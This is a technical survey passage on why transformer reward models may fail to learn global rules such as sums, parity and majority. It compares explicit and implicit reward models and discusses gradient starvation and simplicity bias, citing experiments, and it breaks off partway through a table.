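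Their experiments agree with the theory at short lengths. They trained transformers on parity, majority, the first bit and the mean, with inputs of 4 to 30 bits and ten random starts for each length. Among the runs that learned the rule, the parity solutions became more fragile as the inputs got longer. Solutions for the other three were orders of magnitude less fragile and changed little with length. This supports the view that averages and majorities are much easier to learn than parity. But the theorem describes the solutions, not how training reaches them, and the causally masked transformers used as reward models may behave differently.

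Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on part of the data for random rules over ten bits. The learned rules were less sensitive than the true ones, meaning they depended less on individual bits. A total is not very sensitive, but a rule that depends only on the first item is even less so, so this tendency doesn't clearly favour the total over a partial cue.

*Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (2025) gives less encouraging results for majority. It presents hardness results for gradient descent, the standard training method, with both polynomially and exponentially many examples. The argument relies on limits to how much the gradient, the signal used to update the network, can vary. These results don't rule out success at practical sizes. Hahn and Rofin's transformers learned majority on short inputs, and behavioural cloning matched the expert on LargestSum.

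Exact counting is harder to learn than majority. Yehudai and colleagues trained transformers to report how often each token appeared in inputs of 50, 100 or 200 tokens. With vectors of 16, 32 or 64 coordinates, the error relative to the average count rose as the vocabulary grew, and eventually matched the error from always guessing the average. More layers and heads delayed this but didn't prevent it.

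### Whether it holds on longer inputs

Much of the recent theory on longer inputs uses C-RASP, a small formal language for describing what transformers compute. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet some condition and compare a weighted sum of such counts with a constant. A one-line program computes majority by checking whether the number of ones minus the number of zeros is positive. No C-RASP program computes parity for inputs of every length.

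*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) tested whether this distinction predicts which rules still work on inputs longer than those in training. On a set of algorithmic tasks and 17 simple formal languages, transformers succeeded on those for which the researchers had found a suitable program. LSTMs did well on all 17 languages. That makes sense, because an LSTM can apply the same update at every step, adding each new item to a running total in its memory or flipping a stored bit for parity.

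Later work is consistent with this. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) notes that transformers could in principle represent every task in that set, including those on which they failed at new lengths. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) lists parity among the rules that are provably outside an extended version of C-RASP and that transformers have failed to generalize to longer inputs. In experiments for *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), transformers remained accurate at substantially greater lengths on languages within C-RASP, but their accuracy fell rapidly beyond the training length on languages outside it.

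The positive guarantees depend on an idealised kind of training. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that the theory considers a series of transformers trained on longer and longer inputs, and shows that they converge on a single procedure that works at all lengths. The theory doesn't describe an ordinary training run that stops at a fixed length.

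The theory also predicts that transformers can learn to compute parity on longer strings if the strings contain at most k ones, because a C-RASP program can do this. In practice, they fail even at k = 50. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attribute this failure to the amount of data required. They prove, for two restricted forms of C-RASP, that the number of examples needed is at most exponential in the size of the shortest program. A program for this limited parity can list the even counts up to k, so its size grows with k and the bound is exponential in k. A program that checks for more than k ones only has to include the number k, which takes about log k digits, so the bound is polynomial in k. The bound is also polynomial for a majority rule with a minimum of k ones. In their experiments, transformers generalized to longer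 inputs much better on these two tasks than on limited parity.

The bounds are upper limits, so they don't prove that parity needs that much data. They also assume a learner that knows the maximum program size and checks every possible program against the examples, which gradient descent doesn't do. The experiments give a better reason to expect that a network that compares counts will keep working on inputs of new lengths.

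C-RASP can also compare two totals if both lists are in one input, separated by a marker, and their entries take a few fixed values. The program counts how often each value appears before and after the marker, multiplies each value by the difference between its two counts, and adds the results. This suggests that a transformer that reads both lists together could learn a comparison that works on longer lists. But a reward model reads one list at a time and must return a number, while these guarantees for counts and majorities apply to yes-or-no answers.

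Returning a number for inputs of new lengths appears to be much harder. Yehudai and colleagues trained transformers to count on inputs of 50 tokens with a vocabulary of 32, then tested them on inputs of up to 400 tokens. The error rose sharply as soon as inputs exceeded 50 tokens. The average count rises from about 1.6 at 50 tokens to 12.5 at 400, so the models had to return numbers larger than most they had seen in training. A reward model that outputs totals would have the same problem on responses longer than those it was trained on.

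They also tested four small open language models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, which had to state a count immediately. All four made larger errors on longer inputs, but Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 did much better than Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. The training of the two better models included more code, mathematics or synthetic logic. Yehudai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the transformer architecture. The results for majority suggest the narrower conclusion that exact counts are hard to extend to longer inputs. Results from models this small also may not hold for much larger ones.

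A reward model that uses its whole input can still fail on new lengths. If every list in training has 25 numbers, ranking by mean and ranking by total give the same results, so the model may learn the mean when the goal is the total. The mean still gives equal weight to every number in a list. But when a list of 25 random numbers is compared with a list of 30, the longer list has the larger total about 88% of the time and the larger mean only half the time. By a normal approximation, the model's accuracy falls from 100% to about 62%.

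## Scoring a summary of the response or adding up its tokens

Reward models for language compute their number in one of two main ways. An explicit reward model uses the transformer's final vector h, which acts as an internal summary of the prompt x and the response y:

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y).

Here u holds the weights of a linear output, so the reward is a weighted sum of the summary's coordinates. An implicit reward model has no such output. It compares the probability that a trained language model π gives the response with the probability under a reference model π_ref, usually the same model before training:

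r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where β is a positive constant. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token given the text before it, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The implicit reward is therefore a sum of differences in log-probability, one for each token, as *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) points out.

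Suppose a response has three tokens. The trained model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9, and the reference model gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. The three terms are 0.69, −0.41 and 0, so the reward is 0.29β.

The implicit design looks better for a task such as totalling a list. Suppose the reference model fills a list with 0s, 1s and 2s at equal rates, and the trained model uses probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 instead. With β = 1, each number v then contributes v − 1.31 to the reward, so lists of equal length rank by their totals. An explicit model has to gather the same information at the last token through attention, which takes averages.

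The sum over tokens doesn't restrict an implicit model to local judgements either, because each token's term can depend on everything before it. Rearranging the formula given earlier for the best policy under the RLHF objective also shows that any reward can be written as an implicit one, apart from a constant that depends only on the prompt.

In practice, implicit reward models often do worse on new responses. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds with the same starting language models, comparisons and Bradley–Terry loss. They conclude that implicit models rely more on the particular words in a response.

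### How one comparison changes other rewards

Razin and colleagues calculated how one training step on a single comparison changes the reward of another response. To keep the mathematics manageable, they held the network's internal vectors fixed and let only the final layer change. That layer is u in the explicit model and, in the implicit model, the matrix that turns a vector into next-token probabilities.

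For the explicit model, the new response's reward changes by

η g × h_new · (h_better − h_worse).

Here η is the learning rate and g is the probability the model gave to the wrong label. A new response's reward rises if its summary is more like the better response's summary than the worse one's. The words matter only through these summaries. A language model tends to produce similar summaries for texts with similar meanings, so what the reward model learns from one wording can carry over to another.

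The implicit model's change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each pair contributes the similarity of the two contexts, multiplied by a coefficient:

ρ = [1 if the tokens match, otherwise 0] − p_old(new token) − p_new(old token) + Σ_v p_old(v) p_new(v).

The model's next-token probabilities are p_old at the training token's position and p_new at the new token's position. Pairs involving the better response are added, pairs involving the worse response are subtracted, and the result is multiplied by ηgβ².

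Suppose "sure" and "certainly" are the only likely words in both positions, with a probability of 0.5 each. If the better training response uses "sure", then ρ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 for a new response that also uses "sure", and −0.5 for one that uses "certainly". When the contexts are similar, training therefore lowers the reward for "certainly", although the two words mean the same thing. This happens because the probabilities at each position have to add up to 1, so raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of the words that could have replaced it.

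In the simplest case, where every response is a single token, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model learns nothing about tokens missing from the training data. The table shows an example with β = 1, in which the model is trained to prefer "yes" to "no".

| Answer | Reference probability | Probability after training | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.400 | 0.758 | 0.64 |
| no | 0.400 | 0.103 | −1.36 |
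| certainly | 0.100 | 0.070 | −0.36 |
| nope | 0.100 | 0.070 | −0.36 |

"Certainly" and "nope" lose probability in the same proportion, so their rewards stay equal however long training continues. If a tie counts as half right, the model's accuracy on unseen answers is exactly 50%. An explicit model trained on the same data eventually ranks two unseen answers correctly if the widest-margin boundary between the better and worse training summaries ranks them correctly.

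The theorem assumes that the internal vectors stay fixed and that both models can fit the training data. One-token responses are also especially hard for the implicit model, because it computes its vector from the prompt alone. In a longer response, the later terms depend on vectors that also reflect the earlier response tokens. The theorem therefore shows one way implicit models can fail, but only experiments can show how much this failure matters in ordinary training.

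### Agreement in different words

Razin and colleagues trained all of each model's parameters in their experiments. The first experiment used 80 statements for training and 40 for testing, all of which a language model could agree or disagree with. The better response always agreed and the worse one always disagreed, each in one of four fixed wordings. They trained four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters with three random seeds, then tested them on the original wordings and on paraphrases.

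| Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Original wordings, new statements | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrases, training statements | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrases, new statements | 100% | 1.9% |

The implicit models were far less accurate than chance on the paraphrases, so something in the wording must have caused the errors, probably the opening words. In training, agreement began with "A truthful reply" or "In my view", and disagreement with "Considering the statement" or "My judgement". The paraphrased agreements began with "My response would be", which shares its first word with one of the disagreement openings. An implicit model that had learned to make "My" less likely at the start of a response would give these paraphrases lower scores.

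If so, the paraphrases were accidental conflict pairs, with the first word favouring one answer and the meaning favouring the other. The explicit models followed the meaning, even though the first word was enough to fit every training comparison. This is good evidence that the two designs learn different things from the same data, but the near-perfect and near-zero scores come from only two paraphrases of agreement and two of disagreement.

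### Chat, translation and mathematics

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) had already seen the gap on realistic data. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, they trained both kinds of reward model from three language models, using three preference datasets in turn. On new comparisons from the training dataset, the explicit model was ahead in 52.4% of cases, so neither kind had a clear advantage. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in 95.2% of cases, and the implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and at most 7% lower.

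The implicit models were sometimes more accurate. One trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, beat its explicit counterpart by about one percentage point on two of the five other datasets. But higher accuracy on the training dataset's own test comparisons didn't guarantee higher accuracy on other datasets. When both models started from Gemma-7B and were trained on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, the implicit model was more accurate on that dataset's test comparisons (75.3% versus 71.7%) but less accurate on other datasets (66.3% versus 68.3%).

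Lin and colleagues also used each kind of reward model to choose training examples for a language model over two rounds. Before this stage, both language models had a length-corrected win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4's answers. Afterward, the one trained with the explicit reward had a win rate of 13.9%, and the one trained with the other reward had a win rate of 11.1%.

Razin and colleagues tested the effects of changes in wording and changes in subject separately. They trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with three seeds each, on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a chat dataset labelled by GPT-4. They then tested the models on new UltraFeedback comparisons, on the same test responses after GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated them, and on mathematics and code. The table shows average accuracy.

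| Test comparisons | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit model was more accurate in all 18 runs on both the original and the paraphrased chat responses. Its lead was almost the same on both, at 10.6 percentage points on the originals and 10.8 on the paraphrases. The lead shrank in French and Spanish because the explicit models lost more accuracy than the implicit ones. These results show that the implicit models were worse at judging chat, but not that rewording hurt them more. Razin and colleagues argue that ordinary test responses already differ in wording from the training responses,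 while resembling them in meaning. That would explain the gap on the original responses, but so would any other weakness in judging chat.

The amount of data may also matter. When Lin and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, with roughly 100,000 comparisons, the explicit model led by less than 3 points on new UltraFeedback comparisons for two language models, and there was practically no difference for the third. They also used other language models and training settings, which could also explain the smaller gap.

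A second experiment by Razin and colleagues is stronger evidence of fragility. They trained explicit and implicit reward models on 1,000 comparisons of mathematical solutions from RewardMATH, and both kinds scored about 97% on new comparisons from that dataset. On RewardBench's mathematics comparisons, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%. The team classifies the switch between datasets as a change of wording, but the datasets come from different sources and may differ in other ways.

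Implicit models also did better on code, scoring 74.0% after the mathematics training, compared with 60.4% for explicit models. After the chat training, they led by 22 points on the same RewardBench mathematics set that they failed after training on RewardMATH. Which design generalises better therefore depends on both the training data and the test. Razin and colleagues leave the reasons for the implicit models' advantages to future work.

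Results for finished models show the same pattern as the chat results. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models could tell which of four responses had the style a prompt called for, such as terse and formal or casual and detailed. An explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family ordered 62.7% of pairs correctly, and an implicit one from the same family ordered 55.4% correctly. Both have 8 billion parameters, but this was not a controlled comparison of training methods, so the difference between explicit and implicit designs may not account for the whole gap.

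### Whether the adding is to blame

A sum over tokens could do badly because it includes scores from the middle of a response, where the model hasn't yet seen the rest. To test this, Razin and colleagues trained an explicit model whose linear output used the average of the vectors at every token instead of the last vector alone. Because the output is linear, this is the same as scoring each token's vector separately and averaging the scores:

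u · (h₁ + … + h_n)/n = (u·h₁ + … + u·h_n)/n.

This model behaved much like the standard explicit one. It handled new wording better than the implicit models did but had no such advantage on mathematics and code. An implicit model without the reference probabilities behaved like the standard implicit one. The team ran this check only on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the UltraFeedback data, but it is direct evidence that combining scores from every token doesn't cause the gap. The important difference is that the explicit model computes each score from a vector that has already taken in the token, while the implicit model uses the probability of that exact token.

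A third design supports this reading. A language model reads a response and judges whether it is correct, and the probability of "Yes" is the reward. This reward is also a token probability, but the token is always the same and comes after the whole response. After training on RewardMATH, such models scored 91.8% on RewardBench's mathematics comparisons, much closer to the explicit models' 98.8% than to the implicit models' 51.5%.

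Developers face a separate problem when they use the individual terms of an implicit reward to judge the steps of a solution. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, point out that training constrains only the sum of these terms. If a five-token response should have a reward of 2, the model can give 0.4 to each token, or 2 to the last token and 0 to the rest, with the same loss. A tester can read off each token's contribution exactly, but a large contribution doesn't necessarily mean that the token made the response good.

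Gao and colleagues tested this with reward models for mathematics. In the first test, the models picked the best of several solutions written by the language model that had supplied their training data. In the second, they had to find the first wrong step in solutions with a different layout, some of which had no errors. The table gives results for reward models built on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3. The first score is the percentage of chosen solutions that were correct, averaged over two sets of problems. The second is F1, here the harmonic mean of the accuracy in locating the first wrong step in flawed solutions and the accuracy in recognising fully correct ones. F1 is low if either accuracy is low.

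| Reward model | Picking a solution | Finding wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 27.1 | 38.2 |
| Implicit, trained on comparisons | 26.3 | 27.8 |
| Implicit, trained on right or wrong final answers | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Implicit, trained at every token | 28.1 | 39.1 |

The first two implicit models were almost as good as the explicit one at choosing whole solutions but much worse at finding errors. The last row is Gao and colleagues' method, which averages the terms up to each token and trains that average to predict whether the final answer will be right. It uses the same log-probability ratios as the other implicit models, so the ratios themselves did not prevent those models from finding errors. The explicit model also beat the first two implicit ones at finding errors with two larger language models, but all three were about equal with the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

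### A response that is right only if every step is

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. Some researchers had suggested that implicit models do worse because they might have to learn both, since raising a response's reward also means raising its probability relative to the reference model. But an implicit model can score every right answer at least δ above every wrong one while the total probability of right answers grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If δ equals β, the factor is about 2.7, so a model that almost never produced a right answer before training may still almost never produce one.

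They tested the argument on a problem with an exact global rule, finding a Hamiltonian cycle. This is a route along the connections, or edges, of a network that visits each point once and returns to the start. Each prompt listed the edges of a network with ten points, and each response listed the points in some order. A response is right only if all ten steps follow an edge, including the step back to the start.

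The team trained models based on Pythia-1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters, on 1,000 comparisons and tested them on 200. The explicit models scored 98.0% and the implicit ones 99.3%, averaged over three seeds, a difference of fewer than three test pairs per run. These scores show that adding up tokens is no handicap on this task. The implicit models also generated a route for each of the 1,200 networks, and none was correct. This is strong evidence that a model can recognise right answers without being able to write them.

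The task may even suit a sum. To tell a right answer from a wrong one, a model only has to count the steps that follow an edge, since a right answer has ten and a wrong one has at most nine. An implicit model could do this by giving each point a higher term when an edge connects it to the previous point, and by including the return to the start in the last point's term.

But the high accuracies don't show that either kind of model checked every step. Suppose a model checks each step with probability 1/2 and gives a response the top score if it finds no missing edge. It misses a wrong answer with five missing edges only when it skips all five of those steps, which happens with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. The wrong answer then ties with the right one. If the model gets half of these ties right, its pairwise accuracy is about 98%.

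| Missing edges in the wrong answer | Chance of missing them all | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 25% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 94% |
| 5 | 3% | 98% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 99% |

The number of missing edges in the wrong answers is therefore crucial. According to their appendix, Razin and colleagues built each network by putting the points in a random order, adding the edges needed to make that order a right answer, and then adding each other possible edge with a probability of 0.2. There they describe the wrong answers only as orderings that don't form a Hamiltonian cycle, without stating how they chose them.

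If the team drew the wrong answers at random, most would be easy to reject. A network of this kind has 17 of the 45 possible edges on average, so about six of the ten steps in a random ordering would lack an edge. A model that checked only half the steps would then score about 99%, in line with the reported results. Results were similar with 8 or 12 points and with fewer or more extra edges, but a model wouldn't need to check every step in those versions either.

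Wrong answers that are almost right would be a much better test. Swapping two neighbouring points in a correct route changes only two of its steps, so the new route has at most two missing edges. The model that checks half the steps would score 75% on routes with one missing edge and 87.5% on routes with two, while a model that checks every step would still score 100%.

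## Why training settles on part of the input

A model that checks only half the steps of a route can score 99% when the wrong answers are easy to reject. Training may stop at a partial rule like this because the comparisons don't rule it out, or because the training signal fades once a cue works. The network may also learn some features more easily than others, and conflicting labels may force it to get some pairs wrong. Not all of these causes apply to sums.

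### What the comparisons leave open

Suppose a reward model scores lists of two numbers with a weight for each position. In every training pair, one list is higher than the other by the same amount in both positions. Weights of (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) then give identical reward differences on all the training pairs, so their Bradley–Terry loss is the same, however many pairs there are. But they can rank other pairs differently. For example, the list (0.9, 0.1) has a smaller total than (0.6, 0.6), but weights of (2, 0) give it a higher score, 1.8 against 1.2.

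Pukdee and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a suitable model, Bradley–Terry training recovers the right preferences, but only for the kinds of pair that occur in the data. For limited data, they give a bound on the squared error that depends on what they call connectivity. To define it, they divide two candidate rewards' average squared disagreement on the training pairs by the variance of their difference on the test responses, and take the smallest such ratio for any two candidates. In the example above, connectivity is zero because (1, 1) and (2, 0) never disagree in training. If the differences in the two positions had a correlation of 0.9 instead of 1, connectivity would be a tenth of its value for independent numbers, and the error bound would be ten times as large.

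They also measured connectivity on real data, training a linear output on a frozen language model with 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets. All the models were tested on the same comparisons from UltraFeedback, a chat dataset. Training on SHP gave 78.4% accuracy, against 74.0% for HH-RLHF, although the SHP model separated responses by smaller margins. SHP's connectivity to the test set was nearly five times HH-RLHF's. But PKU-SafeRLHF had only a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and gave about the same accuracy, so the evidence from these four datasets that higher connectivity goes with higher accuracy is only suggestive.

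In LargestSum the numbers are independent, so this problem goes away with enough data. Any model that leaves out a number gets some pairs wrong, and such pairs will turn up in training. The problem can remain with very little data, because a weighted sum of 25 numbers can fit any labels on 25 comparisons of random lists. The parts of an essay or a robot's movement are more likely to vary together. For example, a good writer's opening and ending are usually both good.

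### Many comparisons of few behaviours

The robot experiments by Tien and colleagues show that a large number of comparisons can do little to determine what a reward model learns. Their largest dataset had 52,326 comparisons, but these were all the possible pairs of just 324 trajectories. They made the trajectories by replacing between 0% and 100% of an expert policy's actions with random ones. Many aspects of the behaviour got worse together as the share of random actions rose, so a reward model could rank the trajectories by any of them.

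The table shows the effect of using fewer trajectories. Each cell gives the reward model's test accuracy, then the success rate of a policy trained on its reward.

| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 94%, 4% | 96%, 5% | 97%, 10% |
| Feeding a patient | 89%, 6% | 96%, 44% | 98%, 60% |
| Scratching an itch | 87%, 0% | 92%, 0.3% | 93%, 1% |

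More data helped the feeding robot a great deal but barely helped the other two. In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force of the action, but the reward model also received the arm's joint angles and speeds. Faster trajectories happened to earn slightly more reward in the training data, and the learned reward rose slightly with speed. The trained arm folded up and spun far faster than the arm in the data, so the small error became a large one. Removing the irrelevant inputs improved the policy drastically. It also raised test accuracy slightly, so the comparisons contained some evidence against relying on those inputs.

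A larger network did not reliably help. In one comparison, the larger network's reward was closer to the true reward than the smaller network's on the training behaviour (a distance of 0.21 against 0.23, where 0 is a match), but further from it on the behaviour that policies produced while learning from these rewards (0.71 against 0.60). When simulated labelers got about 3% of pairs wrong, test accuracy stayed as high as before, but the resulting policies were much worse.

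The result was different for HalfCheetah, a task in the appendix with a simulated two-legged runner. Its true reward depends almost entirely on the runner's forward speed, which the reward model received as an input. After training on 780 comparisons, the reward model still scored the poor policy trained on its reward above the expert. After training on 52,326, it gave the expert 816 and the policy 191. Tien and colleagues therefore attribute the remaining poor performance to policy training, and they attribute the better learned reward to the true reward being simple.

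A simple true reward doesn't guarantee a good learned one, though. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney and colleagues also used HalfCheetah. They trained a reward model on synthetic comparisons of clips from a policy that was learning at the same time, then froze the reward model and trained new policies on it from scratch. When they trained the first policy for 8 million steps instead of 1 million, with the same number of comparisons, it performed better but the new policies performed worse.

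The longer practice had filled the dataset with good running. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model therefore had too few comparisons of the bad and middling behaviour that a new policy has to go through as it learns. Tien and colleagues' trajectories, by contrast, ranged from expert to random. The two experiments differ in other ways, but they suggest that the range of behaviour in the comparisons matters even for a very simple reward. In McKinney and colleagues' small grid environments, however, more practice caused no significant increase in failures.

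A different failure did appear there. In one grid, an agent earned reward for staying in an inner room. The policies that supplied the clips rarely left that room, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer room, and some reward networks scored places there highly. Some new policies did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse, earning almost no reward.

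### How a working cue slows the rest

Even when the comparisons rule out a partial cue, the Bradley–Terry loss may provide only a small gradient to correct it. The gradient from each pair is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong label, which is about 0.5 at the start of training. Once a cue puts the right item ahead by a reward margin of 4, that probability is σ(−4), or about 0.018. Any other feature that could have helped on that pair then gets about 1/28 of its original gradient.

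Pairs that the cue gets wrong keep a large weight, so the total effect depends on how many there are. Suppose the cue orders a share q of pairs correctly and a second feature orders all of them correctly. If the model learns only the cue, and the cue differs by the same amount in every pair, the loss is lowest at a margin of ln(q/(1 − q)). The weight is then 1 − q on pairs that the cue gets right and q on pairs that it gets wrong. The average push towards the second feature is

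q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

| Pairs the cue orders correctly | Margin from the cue alone | Average push towards the second feature (0.5 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.1 | 0.375 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.18 |
| 98.2% | 4.0 | 0.035 |
| 100% | 4.0 and still rising | 0.018 and still falling |

A cue that is right 75% of the time therefore hardly slows the learning of anything else. One that is right 98% of the time makes that learning about 14 times slower, and a perfect cue can stop it almost completely.

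This is a poor explanation for a model that counts only half of the numbers in a LargestSum list. If the labels indicate which half of a list has the larger sum, such a model is right about 75% of the time. The missing numbers are independent of the ones it counts, so in a weighted sum the average gradient on their weights stays as large as it was at the start. And if all the numbers vary equally, training a weighted sum from zero raises all the weights at the same average rate, so there is no reason for half of them to get ahead.

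A model is more likely to settle on part of the input when some entries in a total vary more than others. An entry that varies ten times as much as another also has more influence on which total is larger, so its weight grows a hundred times as fast at first, even though a correct sum weights both equally. By the time the model orders most pairs correctly, it may have learned very little about the smaller entries.

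*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect in the case where frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that when two features of unequal strength tend to occur in the same examples, the trained network responds less to the weaker feature the stronger the other one is. The proof covers very wide networks that behave almost linearly and are trained with the usual loss for two-class classification. The Bradley–Terry loss has the same form, with the difference in reward as the network's output.

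The best-known experiment in *Gradient Starvation* is weaker evidence than it looks. A network was trained to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in coloured images. Colour matched the label about 85% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test, and the network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 23.7%. But a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape matched the label only 75% of the time. An ideal predictor for the training data would therefore follow colour whenever colour and shape disagreed, and would score 10% in the test. The network's low test score can be explained by colour being the better cue, so it doesn't show that colour kept the network from learning shape.

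When the team added a penalty on large outputs to the loss, test accuracy rose to 68.4% with the same training images, so the network must have been able to learn the shapes. The penalty keeps margins small, which stops the gradients from fading. However, the team chose the settings using the test images, as is usual for this task, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied how reliable a cue was. They drew ten digits with ten textures and trained linear classifiers on ten fixed representations of the images. They then tested the classifiers on images whose texture was associated with the wrong digit.

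| Texture matches the digit in training | Accuracy on matching images | Accuracy on conflicting images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 86.1% | 50.5% |
| 75% | 91.2% | 38.3% |
| 100% | 98.7% | 0.5% |

Accuracy on conflicting images drops sharply only when the cue becomes nearly perfect, as the gradient calculation predicts. But when the cue is perfect, texture and shape fit the training labels equally well, so the experiment can't show whether accuracy drops because the gradient shrinks or because the training data contain no evidence about which feature determines the label.

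Park and colleagues also trained whole networks on photographs with added textures. Networks first trained on uninformative textures scored 30.5% on conflicting images. Their score fell to 4.7% after one pass through data with a reliable texture cue, and to 0% after 48 passes. If reward models behave similarly, varied comparisons early in training won't protect a model that later trains on comparisons with a reliable cue.

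### Simple features first

Networks also tend to learn simpler features before more complex ones, which is called simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), using artificial data in which each feature alone was enough to determine the label. They considered a feature simpler if its boundary between the classes needed fewer straight pieces.

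One dataset had 50 features. A single threshold on the first feature separated the two classes. On each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four thresholds. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers replaced some of each example's features with values from other examples. Replacing the first feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while replacing the other 49 made no difference. In another dataset, each image combined a digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and the networks ignored the photographs.

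Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature less reliable, so that a network using it alone could reach at most 95% accuracy, while the banded features still allowed 100%. The networks still relied only on the simple feature. This reliance is stronger than we would expect from the gradient calculation, since 5% of the examples still pushed the networks towards the other features.

*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves a simplicity bias in two-layer networks on some data that no straight boundary can separate. The proof also leads to the hypothesis that training to a very small loss strengthens this bias. That could matter for synthetic comparisons without noise, where the loss has no minimum and training can keep lowering it.

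By Shah's definition, however, a total is no more complex than half a total, because each needs only one straight boundary, whatever the weights. Simplicity bias therefore gives no reason to expect a network to ignore half of a list whose entries are equally easy to read. It does predict problems when the correct rule needs several boundaries, as a minimum or an exact count does, and a rough additive cue is available instead.

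Tien and colleagues' results on an itch-scratching task fit this prediction. A scratch succeeds only when three conditions hold at once: the tool touches the right area, the point of contact is far enough from the last one, and the force is not too great. The team gave the reward model every input it needed, removed the irrelevant ones, used error-free labels, and tried more data and larger networks, but the policies still failed. Performance improved drastically when they added an input that indicated whether a scratch had occurred.

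The failure therefore came at least partly from combining the conditions. Tien and colleagues suspect that the reward model relied on cues involving a few variables that held throughout a trajectory. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly or compare the task with one that used the same inputs and a purely additive reward.

### When more data overcomes a simple cue

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that the preference for simple features depends on the amount of data. They treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of the training labels. For N examples, the length of a description is

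bits to describe the rule + N × average bits to correct its predictions.

A simple cue takes few bits to describe, but correcting its errors adds more bits as the number of comparisons grows. Suppose a cue takes 100 bits to describe and orders 90% of comparisons correctly, while the full rule takes 10,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the cue takes an average of 0.47 bits per comparison, so the full rule gives a shorter total description after about 21,000 comparisons. If the cue is right 99% of the time, correcting it takes only 0.08 bits per comparison, and the full rule gives a shorter description only after about 123,000. The bit counts are invented, but they show why it should take many more comparisons for the full rule to replace a more reliable cue.

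The same calculation doesn't favour a partial sum when every entry takes the same number of bits to include. Suppose each weight takes 10 bits and the labels indicate which half of a LargestSum list has the larger sum. Counting 25 numbers takes 250 bits plus about 0.72 bits per label, counting all 50 takes 500 bits, and guessing takes 1 bit per label. The 25-number rule beats guessing only after about 900 labels, but the full sum takes fewer bits than either once there are more than 500. A partial sum is favoured only when some entries are harder to read than others, as when a reader can see a response's length at a glance but has to work to check its third step.

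Marty and colleagues tested their theory on images of digits with colours and small watermarks, and report that networks moved from one feature to the next in the order it predicts. The theory also implies that extra data can do harm, because with enough examples, a complicated cue that works only in the training environment may become worth learning. All of these experiments on simplicity involve classifying images or artificial points. They make it likely that reward models have similar tendencies, but they don't measure how strong those tendencies are when the labels are comparisons.

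### When fitting all the pairs means losing one

A reward model has to fit all its comparisons with one set of parameters. When people disagree about some pairs, the best overall fit can misrank another pair that everyone agrees on. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem by Ge and colleagues proving that this can happen when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and many others.

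In the following example, each response has an accuracy score and a style score. Sixty percent of labelers care only about accuracy, and the other 40% care only about style. The model learns one weight for each score by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, and the last column shows the probability it then predicts.

| First response compared with the second | Share of labels | Labelers who prefer the first | Model's probability |
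|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point more accurate, 1 point worse in style | 49.5% | 60% | 58% |
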